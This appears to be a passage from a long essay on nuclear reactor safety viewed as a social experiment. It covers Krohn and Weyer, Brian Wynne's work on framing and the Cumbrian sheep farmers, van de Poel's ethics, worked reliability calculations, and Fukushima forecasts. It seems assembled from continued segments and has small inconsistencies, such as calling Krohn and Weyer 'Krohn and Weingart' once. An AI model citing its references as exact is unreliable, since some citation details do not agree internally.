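Scientists in a laboratory can be wrong without having to answer for the consequences. According to Krohn and Weyer, scientists gradually won this freedom in the seventeenth century through royal privileges, and it rests on two conditions. Their experiments must have practically no effect outside the laboratory, either because scientists can reverse or interrupt them or because the effects are negligible. Their theories must also have practically no effect on life outside science unless other scientists accept them. No laboratory meets these conditions perfectly, but Krohn and Weyer think this tolerance of mistakes is why modern science has grown so fast.

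Nobody can guarantee that a nuclear plant's failures will have no effect outside it. A plant also differs from a laboratory in what counts as a result. If the power fails during a laboratory experiment, the scientist discards that run and repeats it, without revising the theory. Power cuts and technicians who follow bad checklists are among the main things a theory of reactor safety has to be right about. Safety engineers therefore have to include the disturbances that laboratory scientists keep out, and they often learn of one only after it has caused trouble.

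Krohn and Weyer did not want to call every social change an experiment, so they set three requirements:

- Somebody has a theory, with hypotheses about future events.
- The situation can test the hypotheses, which takes some knowledge of the conditions, some controlled variation and a way to observe the effects.
- An organised research process connects the work to scientific institutions.

Different people can supply these. A utility that only wants to sell electricity can therefore be running part of an experiment.

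There are plenty of hypotheses about reactors, such as the Reactor Safety Study's predicted rates of core melts and losses of outside power. There is also a research process, in which plants file thousands of event reports and national laboratories analyse them. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, compared the study's predictions with an "experimental data base" from operating reactors.

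Controlled variation is much weaker. Owners build and alter plants for commercial and regulatory reasons, and nobody leaves a few plants unrepaired for comparison. Crews also open each reactor every year or two to refuel it, and they keep testing its safety equipment and upgrading its design. This work reveals a lot about the plant and the people who run it, but it also changes the plant during the experiment.

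Without controls, it is hard to tell which assumption an accident has refuted. Some writers blamed Chernobyl mainly on the reactor's unusual design, and others blamed the crew. If the design was at fault, the accident is weak evidence about Western plants, which had a different design. But *Nuclear power after Chernobyl* (1987), an article in *Science*, listed several things that Chernobyl had in common with Three Mile Island: complacency among operators and in the industry, deliberate overriding of safety systems, and operators who did not understand their plant. Engineers could not separate the effects of design and crew as an experimenter would, by changing the design and keeping the crew, because they had only one accident to which both had contributed.

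### The Boeing 737

Krohn and Weyer draw a comparison with the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 in England on 8 January 1989. One of its two engines failed. A 737 can fly on one engine, but the crew shut down the good one, and the damaged engine gave out on the approach, when they needed its power. Relying on press reports from the days after the crash, Krohn and Weyer counted 44 deaths and thought that a miswired fire warning had misled the pilots. The final toll was 47, and the official inquiry later found that the crew had misjudged which engine was damaged.

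Krohn and Weyer's main point, which does not depend on the wiring, is that airlines had in effect been testing the engine, and the assumptions about how crews handle emergencies, with passengers on board. The manufacturer had built 2,800 engines of this type by the end of 1988, and airlines had flown them enough for engineers to measure how often one shut down in flight. Several incidents had occurred in 1987 and 1988, and American regulators had recommended against flying planes with this engine in cold, humid conditions. Experts had assumed that a double failure was too unlikely to matter, but in 1988 both engines of another 737 lost power and the pilots had to land without either.

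Airlines get results from such experiments much faster than utilities do. If 1,000 aircraft each make 2,000 flights a year, a fault that causes one crash per million flights will cause about two crashes a year. In a fleet of 417 reactors, a fault that melts a core once in 20,000 reactor-years would melt one about every 48 years. A plane crash also harms fewer people than a large release of radioactivity, and regulators can ground every plane of that type while they investigate. Reactors may well fit Krohn and Weyer's definition, but they make a poor experiment because there are few trials and a failure can harm so many people.

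### Can people learn from assumptions they never stated?

A meltdown differs from a normal experiment in that nobody plans it in order to learn from it. Krohn and Weyer accept this but reply that operators take the risk knowingly, because they have modelled such accidents in advance. This reply is good enough for treating accidents as evidence. Analysts learned something about the core-melt rate from Three Mile Island even though nobody had intended the accident. But the word "experiment" also suggests an experimenter who chose the trial and is responsible for it. At a reactor, the utility, the manufacturer, the regulator and the legislature share that responsibility, and each can blame the others.

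Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, made a more serious objection in 1988. Krohn and Weyer quote him as writing that the assumptions under test are "neither stated, nor even recognised" and so cannot lead to any social learning. They reply that Wynne was concerned with assumptions hidden even from the experts. Experts already know about other assumptions, and only the public learns of them through an accident. In most of their own cases, they say, scientists had a well-defined research design.

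One of those cases was certainly a designed experiment. Between May 1963 and November 1965, the Atomic Energy Commission funded tests in Idaho to trace radioactive iodine from the air through grass and cows into milk. People breathed the iodine on a test pasture or drank milk from cows that had grazed there. Scientists often changed the design between tests to measure different effects. The commission wanted to use the results to decide where to put reactors and how to plan for accidents.

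But the Idaho tests were ordinary, explicit experiments on people. In the Boeing case, by contrast, Krohn and Weyer write that the experiment "can be reconstructed", which suggests that they supplied some of the hypotheses themselves after the crash. Their reply to Wynne is therefore most convincing for cases where the idea of an implicit experiment isn't needed.

The Browns Ferry fire is a better test of the disagreement. Krohn and Weyer note that the draft Reactor Safety Study had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident. That fits Wynne's description, since analysts had never stated the assumption that such fires did not matter. Yet people did learn from the fire. Krohn and Weyer cite a 1977 Nuclear Regulatory Commission memorandum about new tests of electrical safety systems, which took the danger from a candle into account. The tests found unexpected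 deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

So Wynne went too far in saying that unstated assumptions cannot lead to learning, because an accident can refute them and force people to state them. But he was right about the years before the fire. Safe operation does little to support an unstated assumption. The assumption about cables held during those years, but nobody could count this in its favour because nobody had written it down.

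### What a quiet year teaches

Even for a hypothesis that engineers have stated, a year without an accident at one plant is very little evidence. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the plant's core-melt rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The chance of a year without a melt is e^(−0.0001) at the higher rate and e^(−0.00001) at the lower one. Dividing the second by the first gives

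e^(0.00009) = 1.00009

so the year raises the odds in favour of the lower rate by about one part in 11,000. A quiet year at all 417 reactors would raise them by about 4 percent. Raising them tenfold would take about 25,600 reactor-years, or 61 years of the whole fleet, and a single melt would undo all of it, because a melt is ten times as likely at the higher rate.

An engineer can learn much more about the plant's equipment from the same year. Suppose the plant has two diesel generators and tests each one monthly, for 24 tests a year, and the engineer wants to know whether each generator fails in 3 percent of tests or 6 percent. The chance of a year without a failure is 0.97^24, or 48 percent, at the 3 percent rate and 0.94^24, or 23 percent, at the 6 percent rate. A year without a failure therefore roughly doubles the odds in favour of the 3 percent rate.

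When a diesel fails, the engineer can also find out why, and may discover a cause that threatens the other diesel. Faults can reveal errors in a risk assessment long before an accident does. Plants designed by General Electric, for example, have a backup system for shutting down the reactor if the control rods fail. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, risk assessments rated this system highly reliable, but it had proved much less reliable in service. Anyone with the maintenance records can check such a claim.

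The same critics complained that the NRC was using risk assessments to let owners test and inspect safety equipment less often. In the example, testing each diesel once a quarter would leave eight tests a year, and a year without failures would then raise the odds by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.1. The regulator would be using a prediction to justify collecting less of the evidence that could prove it wrong. There can still be good reasons to test less, since tests wear out machines and crews may leave a valve shut by mistake.

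Fault records can give a rough idea of how much is missing from a list. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this, which he credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events so far. If plants have reported 1,000 faults, and 30 are the only one of their kind, the next fault has about a 3 percent chance of being a new kind. The rule assumes that plants keep operating as before, and it does not distinguish harmless new faults from dangerous ones, so it cannot give the rate of unforeseen accidents. Such an estimate would still be a reason to doubt an analyst who claimed the list was nearly complete.

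### Rules for experimenting on the public

If people test a technology by using it, the rules for medical experiments may help them decide when to use it. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if there is too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. His examples include swarm robots and self-driving vehicles. He reviewed three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code (written after the Nazi experiments), the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule. Nearly all their requirements came under the four principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. He turned these principles into 16 conditions for introducing new technology.

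Informed consent was especially hard to apply to nuclear plants. A patient can refuse a trial drug and bears most of the risk of taking it, but a meltdown endangers everyone downwind, and nobody can identify all of those people in advance. If each of them had to agree, any one could veto the plant, however much it would benefit the others. People also cannot give informed consent to a danger that nobody has discovered yet.

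Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who had described engineering as a social experiment in a 1983 textbook, suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people facing similar risks. Van de Poel points out that they did not say whether the group had to be unanimous. If it does, each member has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that its approval still counts as consent. He asks instead for approval by a democratically legitimate body. To protect minorities, he adds that those affected should have a say in how the experiment runs and be able to withdraw, that vulnerable people need extra protection, and that hazards and benefits should be fairly shared.

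An elected body did approve American reactors, since Congress had agreed to insure them. But the people affected should also be informed, and the AEC withheld its update of WASH-740. According to Krohn and Weyer, the AEC released it only in 1973, after a Freedom of Information Act request. Withdrawing from the experiment is even harder. A family near a plant can move away, at some cost, but Chernobyl's fallout reached people in countries that had no say over Soviet reactors.

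Another of van de Poel's conditions is to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning before experimenting on society. The American programme did not meet this condition, because about 70 commercial reactors were already running when LOFT first tested emergency cooling on nuclear fuel.

He also wants people to expand a technology in deliberate steps, so that early mistakes do less harm and teach more. If the American fleet had been smaller in 1975, fewer plants would have needed correction after Browns Ferry. But small steps work best for faults that appear early and often. A small trial fleet limits the harm from a rare accident, but it provides too little operating experience to show how rare the accident is. Ten reactors would have to run for 300 years without an accident to support a core-melt rate of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and for 30,000 years to support 1 in 100,000.

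Early successes can also tempt people to drop precautions. Krohn and Weyer describe how NASA began flying people on the space shuttle before anyone had confirmed that it was reliable enough, which saved the cost of further tests. The first crews had ejector seats, but NASA later removed them. It also used the flights to justify lower reliability standards, although a handful of safe flights could not have shown that the chance of losing a shuttle was small.

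Van de Poel wrote that more than 50 years of operation had ended the experiment with nuclear power in some respects, but that this was very little experience for storing waste that has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Whether reactors are still experimental also depends on the accident rate the industry claims. The operating record is long enough to test a core-melt rate of 1 in 1,000 but not one of 1 in 100,000.

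### Stopping and undoing

Several of van de Poel's conditions require people to be able to end an experiment that goes wrong. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, a thesis that van de Poel supervised, Bergen (2017) examined what this would take. He calls a nuclear technology reversible if people can stop developing and deploying it and can also undo its undesirable results. He treats both as matters of degree.

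Stopping gets harder with time. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, had argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, too much depends on it. Bergen lists several reasons why reactors are especially prone to this problem. They are very large, take years to build and cost a great deal before they earn anything. They also need fuel plants, trained staff and other infrastructure, and much of the expertise belongs to organisations committed to the same design. Each new plant makes the next one of its kind cheaper or easier, which puts alternatives further behind.

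Countries have nevertheless changed course. Around 1970 France switched from its own gas-cooled design to pressurised-water reactors, which it could do while expanding nuclear power overall. It later got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, so ending the whole programme would be far harder. Germany did end its programme, closing its last reactors in 2023.

Stopping also has drawbacks, because something else has to supply the electricity. Bergen notes that supporters value reactors for their steady output and for climate impacts as low as those of renewable sources. If coal replaces them, people face a different hazard, which they may not have agreed to either. Van de Poel's conditions don't help weigh the hazards of coal against those of reactors, since he asks only whether it is reasonable to expect benefits from the experiment. He left out a comparison of benefits with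 risks because people usually don't know enough about an experimental technology to make one.

Undoing the results is harder than stopping. Germany still has its waste, as does every other country that has run reactors. Bergen writes that engineers have to predict the behaviour of long-lived waste over 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on how a country processes its fuel. Engineers can design an underground store so that later generations can remove the waste if the store performs badly, but this works only as long as somebody remembers where the waste is and can afford to move it.

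## 1988–1992: Wynne on how institutions shape a risk estimate

Some countries reprocess their used reactor fuel by dissolving it in acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. In 1977 Britain held a public inquiry into a plan for a large new reprocessing plant at Windscale (now Sellafield), a nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast. Brian Wynne, who had trained as a materials scientist before turning to sociology, took part as both an activist and a researcher. Over the next fifteen years he argued that a risk estimate depends partly on its framing, by which he meant the choices people make before any calculation about what to count, what to assume and whose conduct to take for granted.

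### The Windscale Inquiry

The inquiry lasted 100 days, as Greenhalgh recounts in *After Parker*. Mr Justice Parker, the judge in charge, heard evidence from June to November, helped by two specialist advisers. He recommended approval, and the plant went ahead after two debates in the House of Commons.

In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), Wynne argued that such inquiries work partly as rituals, because they take the rules and scope of the debate as given. Suppose a villager says she does not trust the company to admit a leak. A lawyer can turn this into a question a court can handle, such as how large a dose of radiation her family would receive. An expert's answer may be correct, but it assumes that the plant runs as designed and that the company reports leaks promptly, which she doubted. Once the judge accepts that answer, a political commitment to the plant can look like a finding of fact.

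The site's later record suggests that such a doubt would have been reasonable. Wynne reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that the operators, intentionally or not, misled an official inquiry into childhood leukaemia about their past discharges. The authorities also prosecuted the operators after Greenpeace accused them of contaminating local beaches above the legal limit.

Still, an inquiry has to exclude some questions to finish, and Parliament could consider whatever Parker had left out. Wynne had also been on the losing side. His criticism applies mainly to how people used the result, when they took an answer about doses to settle the question of trust.

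### Assumptions that fix the answer

Wynne found a clearer example a few years later at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked together. The institute had published *Energy in a Finite World*, an influential study of the world's future energy supply. Its computer models had hundreds of parameters and thousands of variables. Wynne told Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), in *Strife of Brian*, that the results amounted to a call for a new nuclear power station every two days for fifty years, or about 9,000 stations.

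Bill Keepin, who had worked in the institute's energy group, found that the models contributed nothing to these results. Anyone could get the same outputs from the chosen inputs with a pocket calculator, and nobody had validated the inputs. Keepin and Wynne published the finding in 1984. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who had strongly supported the study, had other scientists review their paper and, according to Wynne, told them he could find nothing wrong with it.

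An assumption can also determine how technologies compare. In the late 1970s Herbert Inhaber, a Canadian expert, compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, wind and other sources, from mining to waste. Wynne (2005), in *Some Preliminary Issues for Thinking About Risk and Hydrogen*, praised the approach as sensible but noted that Inhaber had assumed coal would supply the electricity whenever renewable sources could not. John Holdren, an American physicist, had pointed out this assumption at the time.

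To see how much this can matter, suppose that wind power causes 1 unit of harm per unit of electricity and coal causes 20. If coal has to fill in 30 percent of the time, the harm charged to wind is

(0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 20) = 6.7

and if a source as safe as wind fills in, it is 1. Nothing about wind turbines has changed between the two figures. An analyst who wants to choose between them has to predict what kind of backup a country will build, and the country can still decide that.

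### When practice makes the rules

Wynne turned to accidents in *Unruly Technology* (1988), which looked back at Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He called technology "a form of large-scale, real time experiment", as quoted in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (Issues in Science and Technology). So he shared part of Krohn and Weingart's view, but doubted that people could learn from assumptions nobody had stated.

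Wynne thought that the rules for a technology usually follow from practice, whereas the usual view is that experts write the rules first, operators follow them, and accidents happen when somebody breaks one. The people who run a system meet conditions its designers did not foresee, and the workarounds they find become normal. Because each group adapts to its own circumstances, the system can end up with conflicting practices even if its original rules were consistent, and no single group may be in a position to notice the conflict.

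One of his cases was a methane explosion in May 1984 in an underground valve house near Lancaster, part of a scheme for pumping water between rivers. Two Russian sociologists, Кузнецов and Руденко (2021), retell it in detail in *Как объяснить технологические аварии?* ("How to explain technological accidents?"). The official procedure was to keep the washout valves shut and open them fully every few weeks to flush out silt. But each flush left the river muddy for days and anglers complained, so the operators began to leave the valves open all the time to let the silt drain away slowly.

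This left a large empty space in the tunnel, and methane from underground coal deposits seeped into it. When the pumps started, the rising water pushed the gas into the valve house, where it ignited and killed sixteen visitors. Only the operators had known about the new practice. Wynne added that even if experts had known about it, they would probably have missed the danger, because they did not know about the methane.

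An analyst drawing a fault tree would have modelled the system as officially described, with the valves shut and the tunnel full of water. Excellent data on valve failures would not have helped, because no valve failed. The analyst could have corrected one of the two errors by asking the operators how they cleared the silt, but correcting the other would have required a geological survey that nobody had a reason to order.

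In general, however, workarounds are a poor explanation of accidents. Investigators who look closely at a plant after an accident nearly always find that the crew departed from procedure. They would often find the same at a plant that had run safely for years, because crews have limited time and their instructions sometimes conflict. Some trade unions can even halt work by following every rule. At Lancaster the workaround clearly mattered, because a chain of physical causes connects the open valves to the gas. In other cases an investigator would have to show that the workaround contributed to the accident.

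Wynne later described regulators making a similar mistake about food. When British experts considered in the early 1990s whether "mad cow disease" could infect people, regulations already required slaughterhouses to remove the most dangerous nervous tissue from cattle. The experts assumed that slaughterhouses always did so. For more than five years nobody tested this assumption, which was wrong, and people ate unknown amounts of infected material.

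### Four kinds of not knowing

In *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992), Wynne separated four conditions that people tend to lump together as uncertainty.

He used "risk" for cases when people know the odds. If a plant's diesel generators have failed in 30 of 1,000 tests, its engineers can estimate the chance of failure next time at about 3 percent. "Uncertainty" means that people know what matters but not the odds. For example, engineers know that a hydrogen explosion could break a containment building, but they have to rely on judgement to estimate how likely that is after a core melt. "Ignorance" means not knowing what one has overlooked, as when analysts before the Browns Ferry fire did not consider cable fires.

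His fourth condition, "indeterminacy", means that the outcome is still open, often because it depends on what people will do. When a reactor starts up, no study can show how carefully its crew will test the emergency pumps twenty years later, because the future managers have not yet set their budget and the plant may have changed owners. People can reduce uncertainty by measuring, but they reduce indeterminacy mainly by making commitments, such as to a fixed number of inspectors.

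Distinguishing the four conditions helps in deciding what to do next, even though all four can be expressed as probabilities, since anyone can state odds on a future crew's behaviour. An engineer who doubts a pump's failure rate can run more tests, but one who doubts whether the crew will go on testing has to look at staffing, incentives and inspection. The estimate can also change the crew's behaviour, as when a regulator lets owners test less often because the calculated risk is low.

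Wynne thought all four could be present in the same calculation, rather than being steps on a scale from small doubts to large ones. Ignorance matters more as people stake more on the result. An overlooked fault in a single reactor endangers one district, but if a country then builds fifty reactors to the same design, the safety of all fifty depends on the same incomplete list of faults.

### Two pumps and a skipped test

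Risk assessors take the failure rates of parts from past experience. Wynne pointed out that when they apply those rates to a future plant, they are assuming that people will manufacture, maintain and inspect its parts at least as well as people did where the data came from. He took no position on whether this assumption is good, but argued that somebody has to keep checking it because it is about how organisations behave.

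A simple example shows how such an assumption enters the number. Suppose an emergency pump stands idle until needed. It develops faults at a rate λ of 10^-5 an hour, and nobody notices a fault until the next test. At a time t after a successful test, the chance that the pump has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small. This chance starts at zero and climbs to about λT just before the next test, where T is the time between tests. Its average, called the unavailability, is therefore about

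λT/2

A month has about 730 hours, so with monthly tests the pump is out of order 10^-5 × 730/2 = 0.37 percent of the time. If the rulebook requires monthly tests but a short-staffed crew tests only every six months, this rises to 2.2 percent. If the plant has several pumps and their faults are independent, the probability that all of them are out of order at once is the product of their individual probabilities.

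| Pumps that are all out of order | Monthly tests | Six-monthly tests | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.7 in 1,000 | 22 in 1,000 | 6 times |
| Two | 1.3 in 100,000 | 48 in 100,000 | 36 times |
| Three | 4.9 in 100 million | 1,050 in 100 million | 216 times |

Each extra pump multiplies the error by another six, so skipped tests cause the largest errors at the plants with the most backups. Suppose a plant has two pumps, needs them once in ten years, and suffers core damage if both are out of order. The rate of core damage would be about 1 in 750,000 per reactor-year if no tests were skipped, but with skipped tests it is about 1 in 21,000, nearly as high as the Reactor Safety Study's total for all accidents together.

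The factor of 36 depends on the pumps failing independently. If a tenth of each pump's faults also disable the other pump, both are out of order about 38 times in 100,000 with monthly tests and 258 times with six-monthly tests. Skipping tests then raises the figure only about sevenfold, although both figures are much worse than if the pumps failed independently. Testing the two pumps together rather than at unrelated times matters less. It makes a double failure a third more likely, because both pumps have always gone equally long since their last test, but it leaves the factor of 36 unchanged.

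The pumps' failure records may not reveal the problem. Each pump develops about 0.09 faults a year however often anyone tests it. A crew that tests monthly therefore finds a fault in about 0.7 percent of its tests. If the crew tests only twice a year but signs the log for all 12 tests, the logged rate is still about 0.7 percent, and an analyst who reads the log will conclude that the failure rate and the test interval are both as expected. But a fault now lasts three months on average before anyone finds it, instead of two weeks. An inspector could discover the skipped tests by watching the crew's testing or checking the meter that records how long each pump has run.

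### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

People who live near a plant cannot check its pumps, so they often judge a safety claim by the organisation that makes it. Wynne's main evidence for this came from in-depth interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria after Chernobyl.

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto parts of upland Britain. Scientists and ministers at first said the effects were negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, and scientists said the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks, the government extended it indefinitely. More than 4,000 British farms were then under restriction. In Cumbria the number fell from about 500 to 150 within three months, but those 150 still could not sell freely when Wynne published his study in 1992.

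The scientists had based their forecast on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays available to roots. The grass there kept taking up caesium, and the sheep kept eating it. The forecast went wrong in the same way as the pump calculation, by applying data where one of the conditions behind the data did not hold.

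The farmers knew little about caesium but a great deal about sheep. Scientists compared sheep in fenced test plots to find out whether spreading a mineral called bentonite on the ground would lock up the caesium. The farmers warned that hill sheep, which are used to open land, would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but there was so little of it that, as one farmer put it, the flocks would have turned it into a desert within days.

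Another farmer described how officials checked live sheep for radioactivity. One day 13 or 14 sheep failed, but when the official measured those again, only three did. The farmer said that sheep jump about and the counter is hard to hold in place. His suspicion was statistically sound, because if readings vary by chance, measuring only the failures again will remove some false alarms but will never catch a contaminated sheep that passed the first time.

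Many of the farmers also believed that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, because the area still under restriction formed a crescent near the site. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which was about two to one in fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted this, many started talking about a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, which had contaminated much the same hills and which the authorities had been secretive about. The interviewers at first thought that the farmers had not answered the question, but then realised that the farmers doubted the scientists because of how the authorities had treated them after the fire.

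Officials later accepted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The isotope method could show such a mixture. With the ratios above, a sample with equal amounts of caesium-137 from Chernobyl and Sellafield would have a ratio of about 3.3 to one. The method was sound, but officials had claimed more certainty than it justified.

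The farmers were not necessarily right about everything. Some thought that steam from the site's cooling towers had carried the contamination to the hills, but nobody established this. Some thought the scientists had known the truth all along, and some thought them too arrogant to see their own ignorance. Wynne recognised that these beliefs contradict each other and that some farmers expected too much of science. Their distrust was good evidence about how the authorities behaved, but much weaker evidence about where the caesium came from. The farmers also lived beside a site with an unusually bad reputation, so we cannot tell from the interviews how often people elsewhere judge risks this way.

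### What analysts can put into the model

Defenders of risk assessment can reply that analysts have tried to include human conduct from the start. The Reactor Safety Study accounted for technicians leaving valves shut and operators missing steps under stress. An analyst could add skipped tests too.

Suppose inspectors find that 80 percent of plants test their pumps monthly and 20 percent test them every six months. The average chance that both pumps are out of order is then

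(0.8 × 1.3) + (0.2 × 48) ≈ 11 in 100,000

which is eight times the official figure, and the plants that skip tests contribute 90 percent of it. The analyst has to average the results and not the test intervals. The average interval is two months, which gives the right answer for a single pump but only about 5 in 100,000 for two, half the true figure.

This answers much of Wynne's criticism, as long as somebody has found out that a fifth of the plants skip tests. An analyst can include any workaround that people know about, but the operators near Lancaster had told nobody about theirs. A general allowance for human error would not have led an analyst to consider methane in the tunnel.

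A written calculation also has an advantage over a manager's hunch that the pumps are fine, because other people can check it. Holdren could criticise Inhaber's choice of backup because it was visible in the calculation. Keepin could run the figures himself and show that the energy models did nothing. Such an audit also requires knowing where to look, which Keepin did because he had worked in the group. The study had circulated around the world, and most readers took the complexity of the models as a reason to believe the results.

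### Who decides what the question is

Other critics accepted that the Cumbrian farmers knew things the scientists did not, and asked how far the argument extends. In 2002 Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two British sociologists, proposed that people should have a say in technical questions if they have relevant expertise, with or without a formal qualification. The farmers would then have a say in technical questions about sheep, while people in the nearest town would have only the say in the political decision that every citizen has. Without some such limit, it is hard to see why people living near a reactor should not also help decide what failure rate to assign to its pumps.

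Darrin Durant, who studies expertise, argued that Wynne had replaced one barrier between experts and the public with another by portraying ordinary people as constantly examining their own assumptions and experts as incapable of it.

In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, Wynne (2008) replied that his critics had mistaken the subject of the dispute. He agreed that scientists know more than other people about the technical questions they have trained in. But he thought most public conflicts are about which questions matter, and that institutions settle this without discussion when they call something a "risk issue". If people then disagree, officials conclude that those people have misunderstood the risk.

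Wynne told Durant that experts and the public differed because of their circumstances rather than their nature, and that people tend to question themselves less the more power they have. One farmer Wynne interviewed had a brother who worked at Sellafield and also helped on the farm. The farmer had reasons to blame the plant for the caesium, but his valley depended on it for jobs, and he talked openly about being torn. A ministry under pressure could more easily push such a conflict onto somebody else. Wynne's claim about power is plausible, but his cases all involve officials using science as public authority over people with little power. Testing it would also require cases in which a local group had the power and the scientists did not.

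The pump helps show where the two sides disagree. Engineers should estimate how fast it corrodes, and Wynne's argument gives no reason to ask anyone else. Whether the crew will keep testing it is partly a question about management, and a former maintenance worker or a union official may know more about that than a reactor physicist. Collins and Evans could accept both points, because their rule admits anyone with relevant experience. But somebody first has to notice that the test interval is in doubt, and if a hearing admits only pump experts, the question may never come up. A regulator has to stop raising such questions at some point, and Wynne offers no rule for deciding when.

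### Better and worse estimates

Wynne's work supports the claim that framing affects risk estimates, but not the much stronger claim that no estimate is better than another, which he rejected. He told Antonsen and Nilsen that only a hostile misreading could turn his field into the "stupid idea" that people can believe whatever they like. He called his work on the energy models "straightforward science" because it corrected a mistake, and a mistake is possible only if some answers are better than others.

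If the crew actually tests the two pumps every six months, the estimate based on six-monthly tests is better than the one based on monthly tests. Anyone can check this, whatever they think of nuclear power. They can also check that the three-week forecast was off by years.

Some framings differ because they answer different questions. The Reactor Safety Study's comparisons with everyday dangers, for example, counted early deaths but left out later deaths from cancer. A count of either could be accurate, but better data on pumps or radiation cannot show which deaths a country should count.

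## 2011 to the present: Fukushima and the counting of real accidents

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid. Three of its six reactors, Units 1, 2 and 3, were running, and they shut down as designed. Diesel generators kept the cooling pumps going for most of an hour, until a tsunami reached the site. The water flooded generators, switchboards and batteries, and wrecked the pumps on the shore that sent the reactors' heat into the sea. Over the next few days, the cores of all three reactors melted.

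### Thirteen generators and one wave

The plant had 13 backup diesels, and the tsunami disabled twelve of them. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, shows how unlikely this would have seemed to an analyst who treated the diesels as independent. If each has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly twelve fail together is

13 × (0.1)^12 × 0.9 ≈ 10^-11

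or about once in 85 billion years.

Most of the backup diesel generators needed seawater for cooling, but a few used air. Two of the air-cooled generators stayed dry but were useless because the tsunami had flooded their switchboards. A different type of backup helps in a flood only if it and everything connected to it are above the water.

The plant's designers in the 1960s had allowed for a wave of about 3 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. In 2002 the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres, and the regulator did not ask for more. The reactors that later melted stood 10 metres above sea level. In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres if, as a government earthquake panel had assumed, a very large earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench. Managers asked for further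 study and did not build a higher wall. The 2011 wave was about 14 or 15 metres high.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque write in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012) that evidence of past waves above 10 metres in the area had emerged in the 1980s, and that the operator and the regulator ignored it, "deliberately or not". They also say the industry had captured the regulator. Their source for this is a report for Greenpeace, but a commission of Japan's parliament came to much the same view in 2012.

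Suppose a wave high enough to flood the site comes once in 1,000 years and usually melts the cores. The rate of core damage from waves alone is then nearly 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and adding a hundred diesel generators in the same basements would not reduce it. An analyst who assumes that no wave can exceed 5.7 metres omits this risk entirely, however carefully they model the generators.

### The forecast of 1986

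Statisticians had been arguing since Chernobyl about when to expect another severe accident. In 1986, S. Islam and K. Lindgren counted two accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, in about 4,000 reactor-years. They concluded in *Nature* that another was more than 95 percent likely within two decades.

The world then had about 374 reactors, which would accumulate 7,480 reactor-years in 20 years. At a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is 3.7, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−3.7), or 98 percent.

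Letters followed in 1986 and 1987 from A. W. F. Edwards, from F. H. Fröhner, and from T. C. Chow and R. M. Oliver, on how to forecast from so few events. One obvious difficulty is that the rate of 1 in 2,000 is itself a guess from two accidents. A Bayesian can average over all the rates that might have produced them. With a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, k accidents in T reactor-years give a chance of no accident in the next t reactor-years of

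(T/(T + t))^(k+1)

With the figures above, the chance of no further accident is (4,000/11,480)^3, or 4 percent, which leaves a 96 percent chance of another accident. So the uncertainty about the rate hardly affected the forecast, which depended far more on the assumption that reactors would stay as dangerous as they had been.

The next accident on that scale was Fukushima, nearly 25 years and about 10,500 reactor-years later. The accident rate had most likely fallen, because at a constant rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of waiting that long was about 0.5 percent, or 2 percent by the averaging formula.

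The forecast could still be counted as a success, because a reactor at Greifswald in East Germany partly melted in 1989, soon after it started up. But anyone who counts Greifswald should also count two earlier partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. That makes four accidents before the forecast and doubles the starting rate to 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the world should have had about ten more accidents before Fukushima, and it had one. The wider definition makes the prediction of at least one accident correct, but the constant rate behind it then fits the record even less well.

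### Three accidents or twelve

After Fukushima, several groups tried to estimate the accident rate from the record of past accidents. The IAEA keeps no comprehensive public list of core damage accidents, so each group had to compile its own or use an existing one.

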